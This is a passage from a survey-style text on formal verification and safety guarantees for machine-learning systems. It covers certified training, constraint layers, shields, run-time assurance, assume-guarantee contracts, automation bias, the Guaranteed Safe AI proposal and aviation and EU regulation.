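A leading method, MTL-IBP, minimizes a weighted average of the two losses. If the interval bound gets a weight of 0.1, the combined loss is 0.1 · 1.31 + 0.9 · 0.47 ≈ 0.56. Training lowers it partly by keeping the network's intervals narrow. Once the guaranteed lead is above 0, the interval calculation proves that no allowed change alters the label.

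Intervals are cruder than the linear bounds that verifiers normally use, yet they give better results in training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimize. Their method replaces the attack term with one that trains the network to match the outputs of a second network trained to resist attacks. In a controlled comparison, it raised the share of test images with a proof by up to 5.4 percentage points over a method that matches the networks' internal features instead.

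Networks trained to be provably robust are less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks label more than 95 percent correctly. When De Palma and colleagues published MTL-IBP, their network labeled about 80 percent correctly, and about 63 percent provably kept the correct label under any change of up to 2 steps on a color scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were about 53 and 35 percent.

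Part of this loss comes from poor tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that researchers usually report one setting per method, although each method offers a range of trade-offs between accuracy and provability. When they searched the whole range automatically, they often found settings that improved on the published ones in both respects. They also found that the field had advanced less in recent years than its papers claimed, especially for larger input changes.

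Certified training does not by itself guarantee that a network is robust. It lowers the loss on training images, and the newest methods do not minimize a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. The proofs come from a verifier run after training, which checks one image at a time, so each new image needs its own proof.

### Rules in the loss and rules in the architecture

An older way to teach a network a rule is semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. The network gives a probability for each of several yes-or-no statements, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the statements jointly satisfy the rule. Suppose a patient must belong to exactly one of three triage categories, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. Treating these as independent, the chance that exactly one is true is

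0.7 · 0.8 · 0.8 + 2 · (0.3 · 0.2 · 0.8) = 0.54

and the loss is −ln 0.54 = 0.61. This is weighted model counting inside a training algorithm. But a low average loss still allows violations, so semantic loss encourages a rule without ensuring it.

Constraint layers are final network layers that ensure the output obeys a rule by changing it, where necessary, to the nearest output that does. In 2025, Stoian and Giunchiglia presented such a layer for programs that generate artificial data tables. It handles rules that combine linear inequalities with "or", and it eliminated all violations. Πnet, another constraint layer from the same year, projects the output onto any convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

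A patient's ten-year risk of diabetes cannot be lower than their five-year risk. Suppose a network predicts 8 percent for five years and 6 percent for ten, when the true risks are 5 and 6 percent. The nearest pair that satisfies the rule is 7 and 7 percent, which reduces the total squared error from 9 to 5. When the truth lies in a convex set, as it does here, moving a prediction to the nearest point of that set never takes it further from the truth. A cruder layer that raised the ten-year risk to 8 percent would also satisfy the rule, but it would increase the error to 13.

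Barring rounding errors and bugs, the guarantee holds for every input and needs no verifier. It applies only to rules about the output, or about how the output relates to the given input. A rule that compares two patients, such as "less oxygen never lowers the score", needs a different architecture.

### A clinical rule and the alarm threshold

Gisolfi used a verifier to choose one design parameter, the threshold of a medical alarm. When a bedside monitor sounds, a nurse can often handle the problem, but severe cases need a doctor. Gisolfi trained two models on intensive care and step-down unit data from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to predict which alerts were severe. One model learned from a nurse's judgments and the other from a doctor's, and each consisted of ten decision trees.

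He then wrote six rules, each describing patients for whom the model must always call a doctor. For each rule, he tried 50 thresholds and used a SAT solver to find the highest one at which no counterexample exists. Lowering the threshold can only add calls, so a rule that holds at one threshold also holds at every lower one. In this table, a low number means that the model has to call a doctor very readily to satisfy the rule:

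| Always call a doctor if | Nurse's model | Doctor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen is at most 75% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Heart rate is at most 20 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Heart rate is above 130 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Respiratory rate is above 30 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Blood oxygen is at most 85% and respiratory rate is above 30 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Blood pressure is above 150 over 100 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0, the model calls a doctor for every alert. Neither model could satisfy the blood pressure rule in any other way, so satisfying it causes a false alarm in every mild case. For the nurse's model, a threshold of 0.27 satisfies the other five rules. The doctor's model cannot satisfy even the first rule without calling a doctor every time.

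False alarms are already a serious problem in clinical settings, where Rath and Hughes, in *Optimizing Early Warning Classifiers to Control False Alarms*, cite rates as high as 72 to 99 percent. They train a classifier under the opposite kind of constraint, which requires a minimum share of alarms to be correct. A hospital that imposed both constraints might find that no threshold meets them.

The guarantee also covers only patients whose measurements are within 0.08 standard deviations of those in the training data. When Gisolfi widened this limit to 0.25, the threshold for the first five rules fell from 0.27 to 0.14 for the nurse's model. With no limit, neither model satisfied any of the rules at a useful threshold.

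For rules this simple, a separate check on the model's output seems better, although Gisolfi presents not needing one as an advantage for hospitals. A line of code that calls a doctor whenever blood oxygen is at most 75 percent would satisfy the first rule for every patient and add no alarms for patients above that level. The verifier's result is still useful for choosing a model, because it is worrying if a model that has learned to recognize severe cases can ignore an oxygen level of 75 percent.

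### Shields

A shield is a systematic version of such a check for systems that act repeatedly. It blocks any action that could leave the system unable to stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

One of their examples is a 100-liter water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out per second at all times. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The algorithm that builds a shield treats the water flow as an opponent and works backward from the states to avoid. For a simple version of the tank, the result can be worked out by hand:

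- Open the valve only if the tank holds at most 94 liters, because the level can rise by 6 liters in three seconds.
- After three seconds, keep it open for another second only at 98 liters or less.
- Close it only at 3 liters or more, because the level can fall by 3 liters.
- After three seconds, keep it closed for another second only at 1 liter or more.

At least one action is always available, so the tank stays safe whatever action the learned program selects. The program can choose among the available actions to save energy, and the shield protects the tank even during training. For a 5-liter tank, the algorithm would find no shield, since the valve must open sooner or later and that can add 6 liters.

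The shield is built without examining the learned program, so the size of that program does not matter. However, the shield depends on the model of the tank. If 3 liters can flow in per second, opening the valve at 94 liters may cause an overflow. The model must also be small enough to analyze completely, which is realistic for a tank but not for city traffic.

### Proofs about training code

Bugs in training code are hard to notice, since a model may perform badly for many other reasons. Selsam, Liang and Dill addressed this problem in 2017 with Certigrad, a training system written in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Training adjusts a model's parameters using gradients, which indicate how the loss changes with each parameter. Certigrad estimates these gradients from random samples. They proved that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that individual estimates may be too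 high or too low but their average is the true gradient.

An error in Certigrad's code, such as a wrong sign, would make its correctness proof fail. When Selsam and colleagues trained an image model with Certigrad, the loss fell at the same rate as with TensorFlow, a widely used training system, but training took roughly a quarter longer. The proof treats numbers as exact and assumes that an ordinary software library does the arithmetic correctly.

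Correct gradients do not make a correct model. A triage model trained on biased records with Certigrad would learn the bias, without programming errors. Bagnall and Stewart came closer to a guarantee about the model in 2019 with MLCert, which uses another proof checker, Coq. They proved a bound on how much higher a model's error rate can be on new data than on its training data. If k bits store the model's parameters and there are n training examples, a bound of this kind is

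√((k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality after dividing δ among the 2ᵏ models that training could have produced. With k = 1,000 bits, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error rate on new data is at most 7.6 percentage points higher than on the training examples. For a network with 50,000 32-bit parameters, the formula gives more than 300 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

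### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance leaves a component unverified, monitors it in operation, and switches to a verified fallback when a safety condition is about to fail. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident.

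Suppose a car drives at 20 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller brakes at 5 meters per second squared. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes may take another 0.1 seconds to respond, so the complex controller could accelerate for 0.2 seconds after a check before braking begins. If it can accelerate at up to 3 meters per second squared, the car could cover 4.1 meters and reach 20.6 meters per second in that time. Stopping then takes 20.6² / (2 · 5) = 42.4 meters. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback while the obstacle is at least 46.5 meters away.

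If the road is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the car needs 89 meters to stop, and the monitor switches far too late. The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If it relies on the same neural network as the complex controller, it will fail to detect whatever that network fails to detect, such as the traffic cones in front of the orange car.

SOTER, which Desai, Ghosh and colleagues presented in 2019, is a programming framework for building robots this way. The programmer supplies both controllers and defines a set of safe states and a smaller set of safer ones. SOTER guarantees safety if the following conditions hold:

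1. The fallback never leaves the safe states and eventually reaches the safer ones.
2. From a safer state, no action can lead out of the safe states within two monitoring periods.

The monitor switches to the fallback if the robot could leave the safe states within two periods, and switches back when the robot reaches a safer state. Using a separate set of safer states for switching back prevents constant switching at the boundary.

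In 104 hours of simulated drone flight, the fallback took control 109 times to prevent a possible failure, and the unverified controllers were in charge more than 96 percent of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, each time because the computer did not run the fallback soon enough after the monitor switched to it. The proof holds only if every component runs on time, which the operating system did not ensure. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes.

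Fighter aircraft already use a similar design with a human as the unverified controller. Since 2014, F-16s have had a system that compares the plane's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots.

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that machine-learning agents flew in DARPA's tests, was built to carry experimental control software. Its computers monitor quantities such as the load on the airframe and the wings' angle to the airflow. If any of these exceeds its limit, the computers disconnect the experimental software, and the safety pilot takes over with the standard F-16 controls. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, in which the two planes came within 2,000 feet of each other.

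This record shows that the arrangement was workable, but it is weak evidence about the AI agents. Even if the pilots had not needed to intervene on any of the 21 flights, the true rate of needed interventions could still be as high as 13 percent of flights, at 95 percent confidence. The team also changed the software between flights, so the flights were not repeated tests of one system. The fallback was a trained pilot, whose behavior nobody can formally verify.

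### Guarantees for the model or for its surroundings

| Method | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided synthesis | The model, for all inputs, if the loop ends |
| Certified training | The model, for each input that a verifier has checked |
| Semantic loss | Nothing |
| Constraint layer | The model's output, for all inputs |
| Threshold tuning | The model, near its training data |
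| Shield, run-time assurance | Only the behavior of the system around the model |
| Verified training code | The training procedure, not the model |

Luckcuck recommends a "governor" that keeps a learned component's output within safe limits, and wants learned components to have no direct control over a machine's movements. He notes that a governor written as an ordinary program would itself need verification, although it is likely to be simpler than the component it monitors.

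One objection to all these methods is that they reduce accuracy. This is a strong objection to certified training, but the diabetes example shows that it does not apply to every constraint. Even a true rule can lower measured accuracy, however, as the shaking rule did for Kumar's earthquake model. The unconstrained model may have relied on a quirk of the Christchurch data, in which case its higher accuracy would not have carried over to other earthquakes.

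More basically, none of these methods can enforce a property that nobody can write down, such as recognizing every pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole system instead. This gives the designer a precise goal, but the difficulty remains because a car must still detect an object to keep its distance from it.

Seshia and colleagues themselves believe that correct-by-construction synthesis of AI-based systems will be "difficult, if not impossible" in many settings, such as autonomous driving, because verification is usually undecidable and the environment is too hard to model. They therefore recommend combining verification during design with monitoring and a verified backup during operation.

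This is a sensible compromise for a car because slowing down is usually safer than continuing when something is wrong, though a sudden stop on a highway can cause a crash. A sepsis alarm has no comparable fallback, since a patient can die if it stays silent, and sounding for everyone makes it useless.

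## From verified components to a trustworthy decision system

Most of the methods described so far give guarantees about parts of a system, such as a sampler, a neural network or a braking fallback, but patients and passengers are affected by what the whole system does. Wing asks how a property verified for one component "lifts" to the system, and which properties do not carry over.

Some fairness properties can hold for every component and still fail for the whole system. Suppose a company first screens résumés and then scores interviews. In each step, applicants from group B pass at 85% of group A's rate, so each step satisfies the 80% rule. Over both steps the ratio is 0.85 · 0.85 ≈ 0.72, so the process as a whole violates the rule.

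### Contracts and the union bound

For safety, engineers usually connect the parts with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs and surroundings with a guarantee that the component must meet whenever the assumption holds. A car that brakes for obstacles might have two:

- Perception: if the air is clear, the estimated distance to the obstacle is within 1 meter of the true distance.
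- Braking: if the estimate is within 1 meter of the true distance, the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

The perception component guarantees what the braking component assumes, so their combined contract only has to assume clear air. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) gives the general definition of this combination, in which both guarantees must hold and each component's guarantee can satisfy part of the other's assumption.

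Suppose perception breaks its contract on at most 1 percent of drives and braking on at most 2 percent. A collision in clear air requires at least one broken contract, so

Pr[collision in clear air] ≤ 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03

This is called the union bound, and it holds however the two kinds of failure are related. If they are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 0.0298. If every perception failure coincides with a braking failure, the chance is 0.02.

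*ScenicProver*, the tool for verifying learned systems part by part, applies the union bound to success probabilities, so 0.99 and 0.98 combine to 0.99 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.97. If the two figures come from tests, each also has a confidence level. The tool multiplies these levels, so two bounds with 95 percent confidence give a combined bound with about 90.3 percent confidence. Multiplying them requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. Without that assumption, the union bound adds the two 5 percent chances of error and gives 90 percent confidence.

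The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. To keep a system of 100 equally reliable parts below one failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to show that each part fails less than once in 100 billion hours.

A contract also guarantees nothing when its assumption is false. In fog, the perception component cannot break its contract, however wrong its estimates are. If 5 percent of drives are in fog, the bound on all collisions is 0.05 + 0.03, or 8 percent.

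### An emergency brake with three sensors

The main case study in *ScenicProver* illustrates contracts with a simulated car that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three values. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow, but the camera has no guarantee.

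When both conditions hold, two of the three values lie within the permitted error, so the median does too, whatever the camera reads. For example, if the true distance is 30 meters and the radar reads 29.5, the laser 30.4 and the camera 80, the median is 30.4. The researchers proved this in the proof checker Lean. The proof covered 35 percent of the simulated scenes, so they could use all their simulation time on the other 65 percent.

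After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed with 99.8 percent confidence that the probability of the car keeping its distance was at least 94.59 percent with the sensor guarantees and at least 91.55 percent without them. With the guarantees, 15 minutes of simulation gave a stronger result than eight hours without them.

The result still allows the car to fail in about one scene in 18, and parts of it rest on the assumptions that the manufacturers' guarantees were true and that full braking works as intended at least 99 percent of the time. The simulated camera added a little random noise to the true distance instead of using a neural network, so the study avoided the hardest part of verifying a learned system.

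### Components that fail together or change each other's inputs

Engineers often add a second sensor, hoping that both will rarely fail at once. If each of two detectors misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss one in a million. But suppose all the misses occur in fog, where 1 percent of obstacles appear. If each detector independently misses 10 percent of the obstacles in fog, each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss 0.01 · 0.1 · 0.1, or one in 10,000. The union bound remains valid here, but multiplying the two overall rates gives an answer 100 times too low.

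Bensalem and colleagues therefore recommend a single error rate for the whole perception model only when perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere. If they are related, the analysis needs a separate guarantee for each input.

To get such guarantees, they propose a monitor that groups past inputs into boxes and estimates an error rate for each box. They also estimate how often new inputs fall inside the boxes. They do not combine the two estimates into one guarantee, but leave that to future work.

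A component can also satisfy its contract and still make the next one less reliable. Suppose one program copies vital signs from ambulance notes into a form, and a triage model reads the form. The copying program's contract requires every value it enters to be correct, and the program meets this requirement by leaving 5 percent of oxygen values blank. If the triage model fails on 2 percent of complete forms and 20 percent of forms without an oxygen value, its overall failure rate is 0.95 · 2 + 0.05 · 20 = 2.9 percent. The union bound still holds, but the 2 percent figure applies only to complete forms, and the triage model's contract doesn't state that assumption.

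### Deriving a requirement for the camera

Perception is the hardest component to write a contract for. Seshia and colleagues propose deriving its contract from a requirement for the whole car. In the run-time assurance example, the car had to switch to its braking controller while the obstacle was at least 46.5 meters away. If its software switches as soon as the estimated distance falls to 60 meters, perception must not overestimate the distance by more than 13.5 meters.

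This lets engineers measure a number instead of defining every possible obstacle. The evidence that the network meets the requirement still normally comes from a sample of images, and that evidence may no longer hold in new surroundings.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how far such a guarantee carries over to a new environment. Their first test is a simulated agent that must reach a target in a 12-by-12 square without hitting barricades on two sides. The agent knows its own position but gets only noisy estimates of the target's. The method has three steps:

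1. Abstraction: divide the square into 576 tiles, record 200 estimates in each, and compute a range for the probability of each possible estimate.
2. Verification: use a model checker, a program that analyzes all possible sequences of steps, to find the lowest chance of success that any probabilities within these ranges allow.
3. Validation: record runs in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to compute how likely it is that the new probabilities lie within the old ranges.

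The result is a nested guarantee, such as 70 percent confidence that the agent succeeds at least 80 percent of the time in the new environment.

For ten starting positions, the verified lower bounds on the chance of success ranged from 69 to 84 percent. The agent succeeded in every recorded run in the original environment, so these bounds are very conservative. They also depend heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, halving the tile width from one unit to half a unit raised the bound from 3.6 to 99.98 percent, although the main results also come from half-unit tiles.

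In the validation step, four sets of runs from the unchanged environment got a confidence of 65 to 78 percent. Ten changed environments, in which the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent, all got zero. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes that they could not clearly classify, which makes this separation less impressive. The percentages are also medians over the tiles, so up to half of the tiles may have a lower confidence, while the guarantee requires the ranges to be right everywhere.

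A second test used an actual vision network to estimate a car's position from pictures as the car gathered momentum to climb a hill. The reported bound was 99.9 percent, but it applied to starting points where the car was already moving fast and was only a few steps from the top. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation, since even these small problems produced models with 16,000 to 23,000 transitions.

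### People as components

In medicine and sentencing, the last component is usually a person who can overrule the program, but experiments show that people's errors often follow the program's. If a program is wrong on 10 percent of images and a radiologist on 20 percent, both may therefore be wrong on more than the 2 percent that independent errors would give.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 1999 with students performing a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

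Training reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 percent. At the inexperienced group's rate, wrong suggestions on 10 percent of images would lead to wrong ratings on about 8 percent of all images, compared with 2 percent if the group rated those images as accurately as it did with correct suggestions.

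Showing people what a program's prediction is based on may not help much. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without help. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding images that showed what the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this effect.

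By contrast, in a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions made with and without a risk score and found that the score had little effect overall. Judges may therefore either ignore a score or rely on it too much, and if they ignore it, a guarantee about the score has little bearing on the decision.

Engineers cannot take a single rate of over-reliance from these results and use it in the union bound, because the rate depends on the task, the person's experience and how often the program errs. A hospital therefore has to test its staff and the program together. It should also repeat the test after improving the program, since people may check a program less carefully when it is usually right.

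### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The 17 researchers include Seshia, Wing and Russell. The guarantee has three ingredients:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
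- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not

These correspond roughly to E, Φ and the verification tool in ordinary formal verification. The world model is broader than E, however, because it must cover all future effects that matter for safety. A specification for a medical chatbot could then concern what happens to patients instead of which words the chatbot produces.

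Dalrymple and colleagues grade each ingredient by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Ingredient | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
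| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only levels 8 to 10 of its verifier scale as strong enough. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much a search can miss in finite time, and level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. A standard set of tests reaches only level 2.

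The examples they give differ greatly in difficulty. One is translating a program between programming languages. The specification is that both versions behave alike, and the world model only has to describe the program's inputs and possible attackers. Another is a medical diagnosis system, which would need a model of the human body and a specification of precise diagnosis and effective treatment, and no one has either. The sepsis alarm shows how far away this is, because its makers and evaluators could not even agree on when sepsis begins.

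The most common criticism concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model, such as human biology. He adds that even with a correct model, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

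They offer three replies to the claim that the world is too complex. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. With an error probability of one in 1,000 per step, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps.

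Their second reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take.

Finally, they point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write them down, but doing so does not make a proof from doubtful assumptions more reliable than a test.

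Another dispute is whether AI can make proofs easier to write. Dickson doubts that it will help in time, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to write most proofs, which a small trusted program can then check. Recent experience supports Dalrymple and colleagues on this point. The Lean proofs for the emergency brake in *ScenicProver* took a long time to write by hand. For a drone of similar complexity, the AI tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them. But the computer generated the statements to be proved from contracts that people had written, and writing proofs faster does not make those contracts more realistic.

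Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the British research agency ARIA to put these ideas into practice. The plan was to develop languages for world models and specifications, build AI systems that produce proofs, and run trials in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a new laboratory for the machine-learning part and shifted the program toward general tools for modeling and proof.

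The proposal is most convincing for narrow devices, where the specification is short and most of what must be modeled is inside the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

### What certifiers accept

Terrier attributes the difficulty of certifying learned components partly to weak specifications, because an inspector cannot trace a learned parameter back to a requirement. Since 2011, makers of ordinary aircraft software have been able to replace some tests with formal proofs. For learned components, though, regulators mostly ask for statistical evidence and treat proof as optional.

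In its 2024 guidance for machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to show how well a model's performance carries over from its training data to new data. EASA accepts formal methods as one way to check that a model is stable. In November 2025, it proposed turning this kind of guidance into specifications for the industry, with further rules to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

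In 2019, the standards bodies SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe began work on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. It covers the development process, from collecting data to testing the finished system. Developers can use formal proofs as part of their evidence, but the approach does not depend on them.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the only one of these documents devoted to formal methods. It explains how to use them to assess the robustness of neural networks. The standard is voluntary and sets no minimum level of robustness for products.

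The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Their makers must state the accuracy in the instructions and test each system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. These requirements do not mention formal proof. The Act also does not set the thresholds, so a sepsis alarm and a hiring program can have very different ones.

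| Rule or standard | Formal proof | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance and proposal | Allowed | Expected |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Allowed | Expected |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Main subject, but voluntary | Not its subject |
| EU AI Act | Not mentioned | Required |

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Military systems are exempt, and aircraft remain mainly under aviation law.

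The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and can overrule that output. But awareness is a weak safeguard, and makers do not have to measure how often users catch the system's errors.
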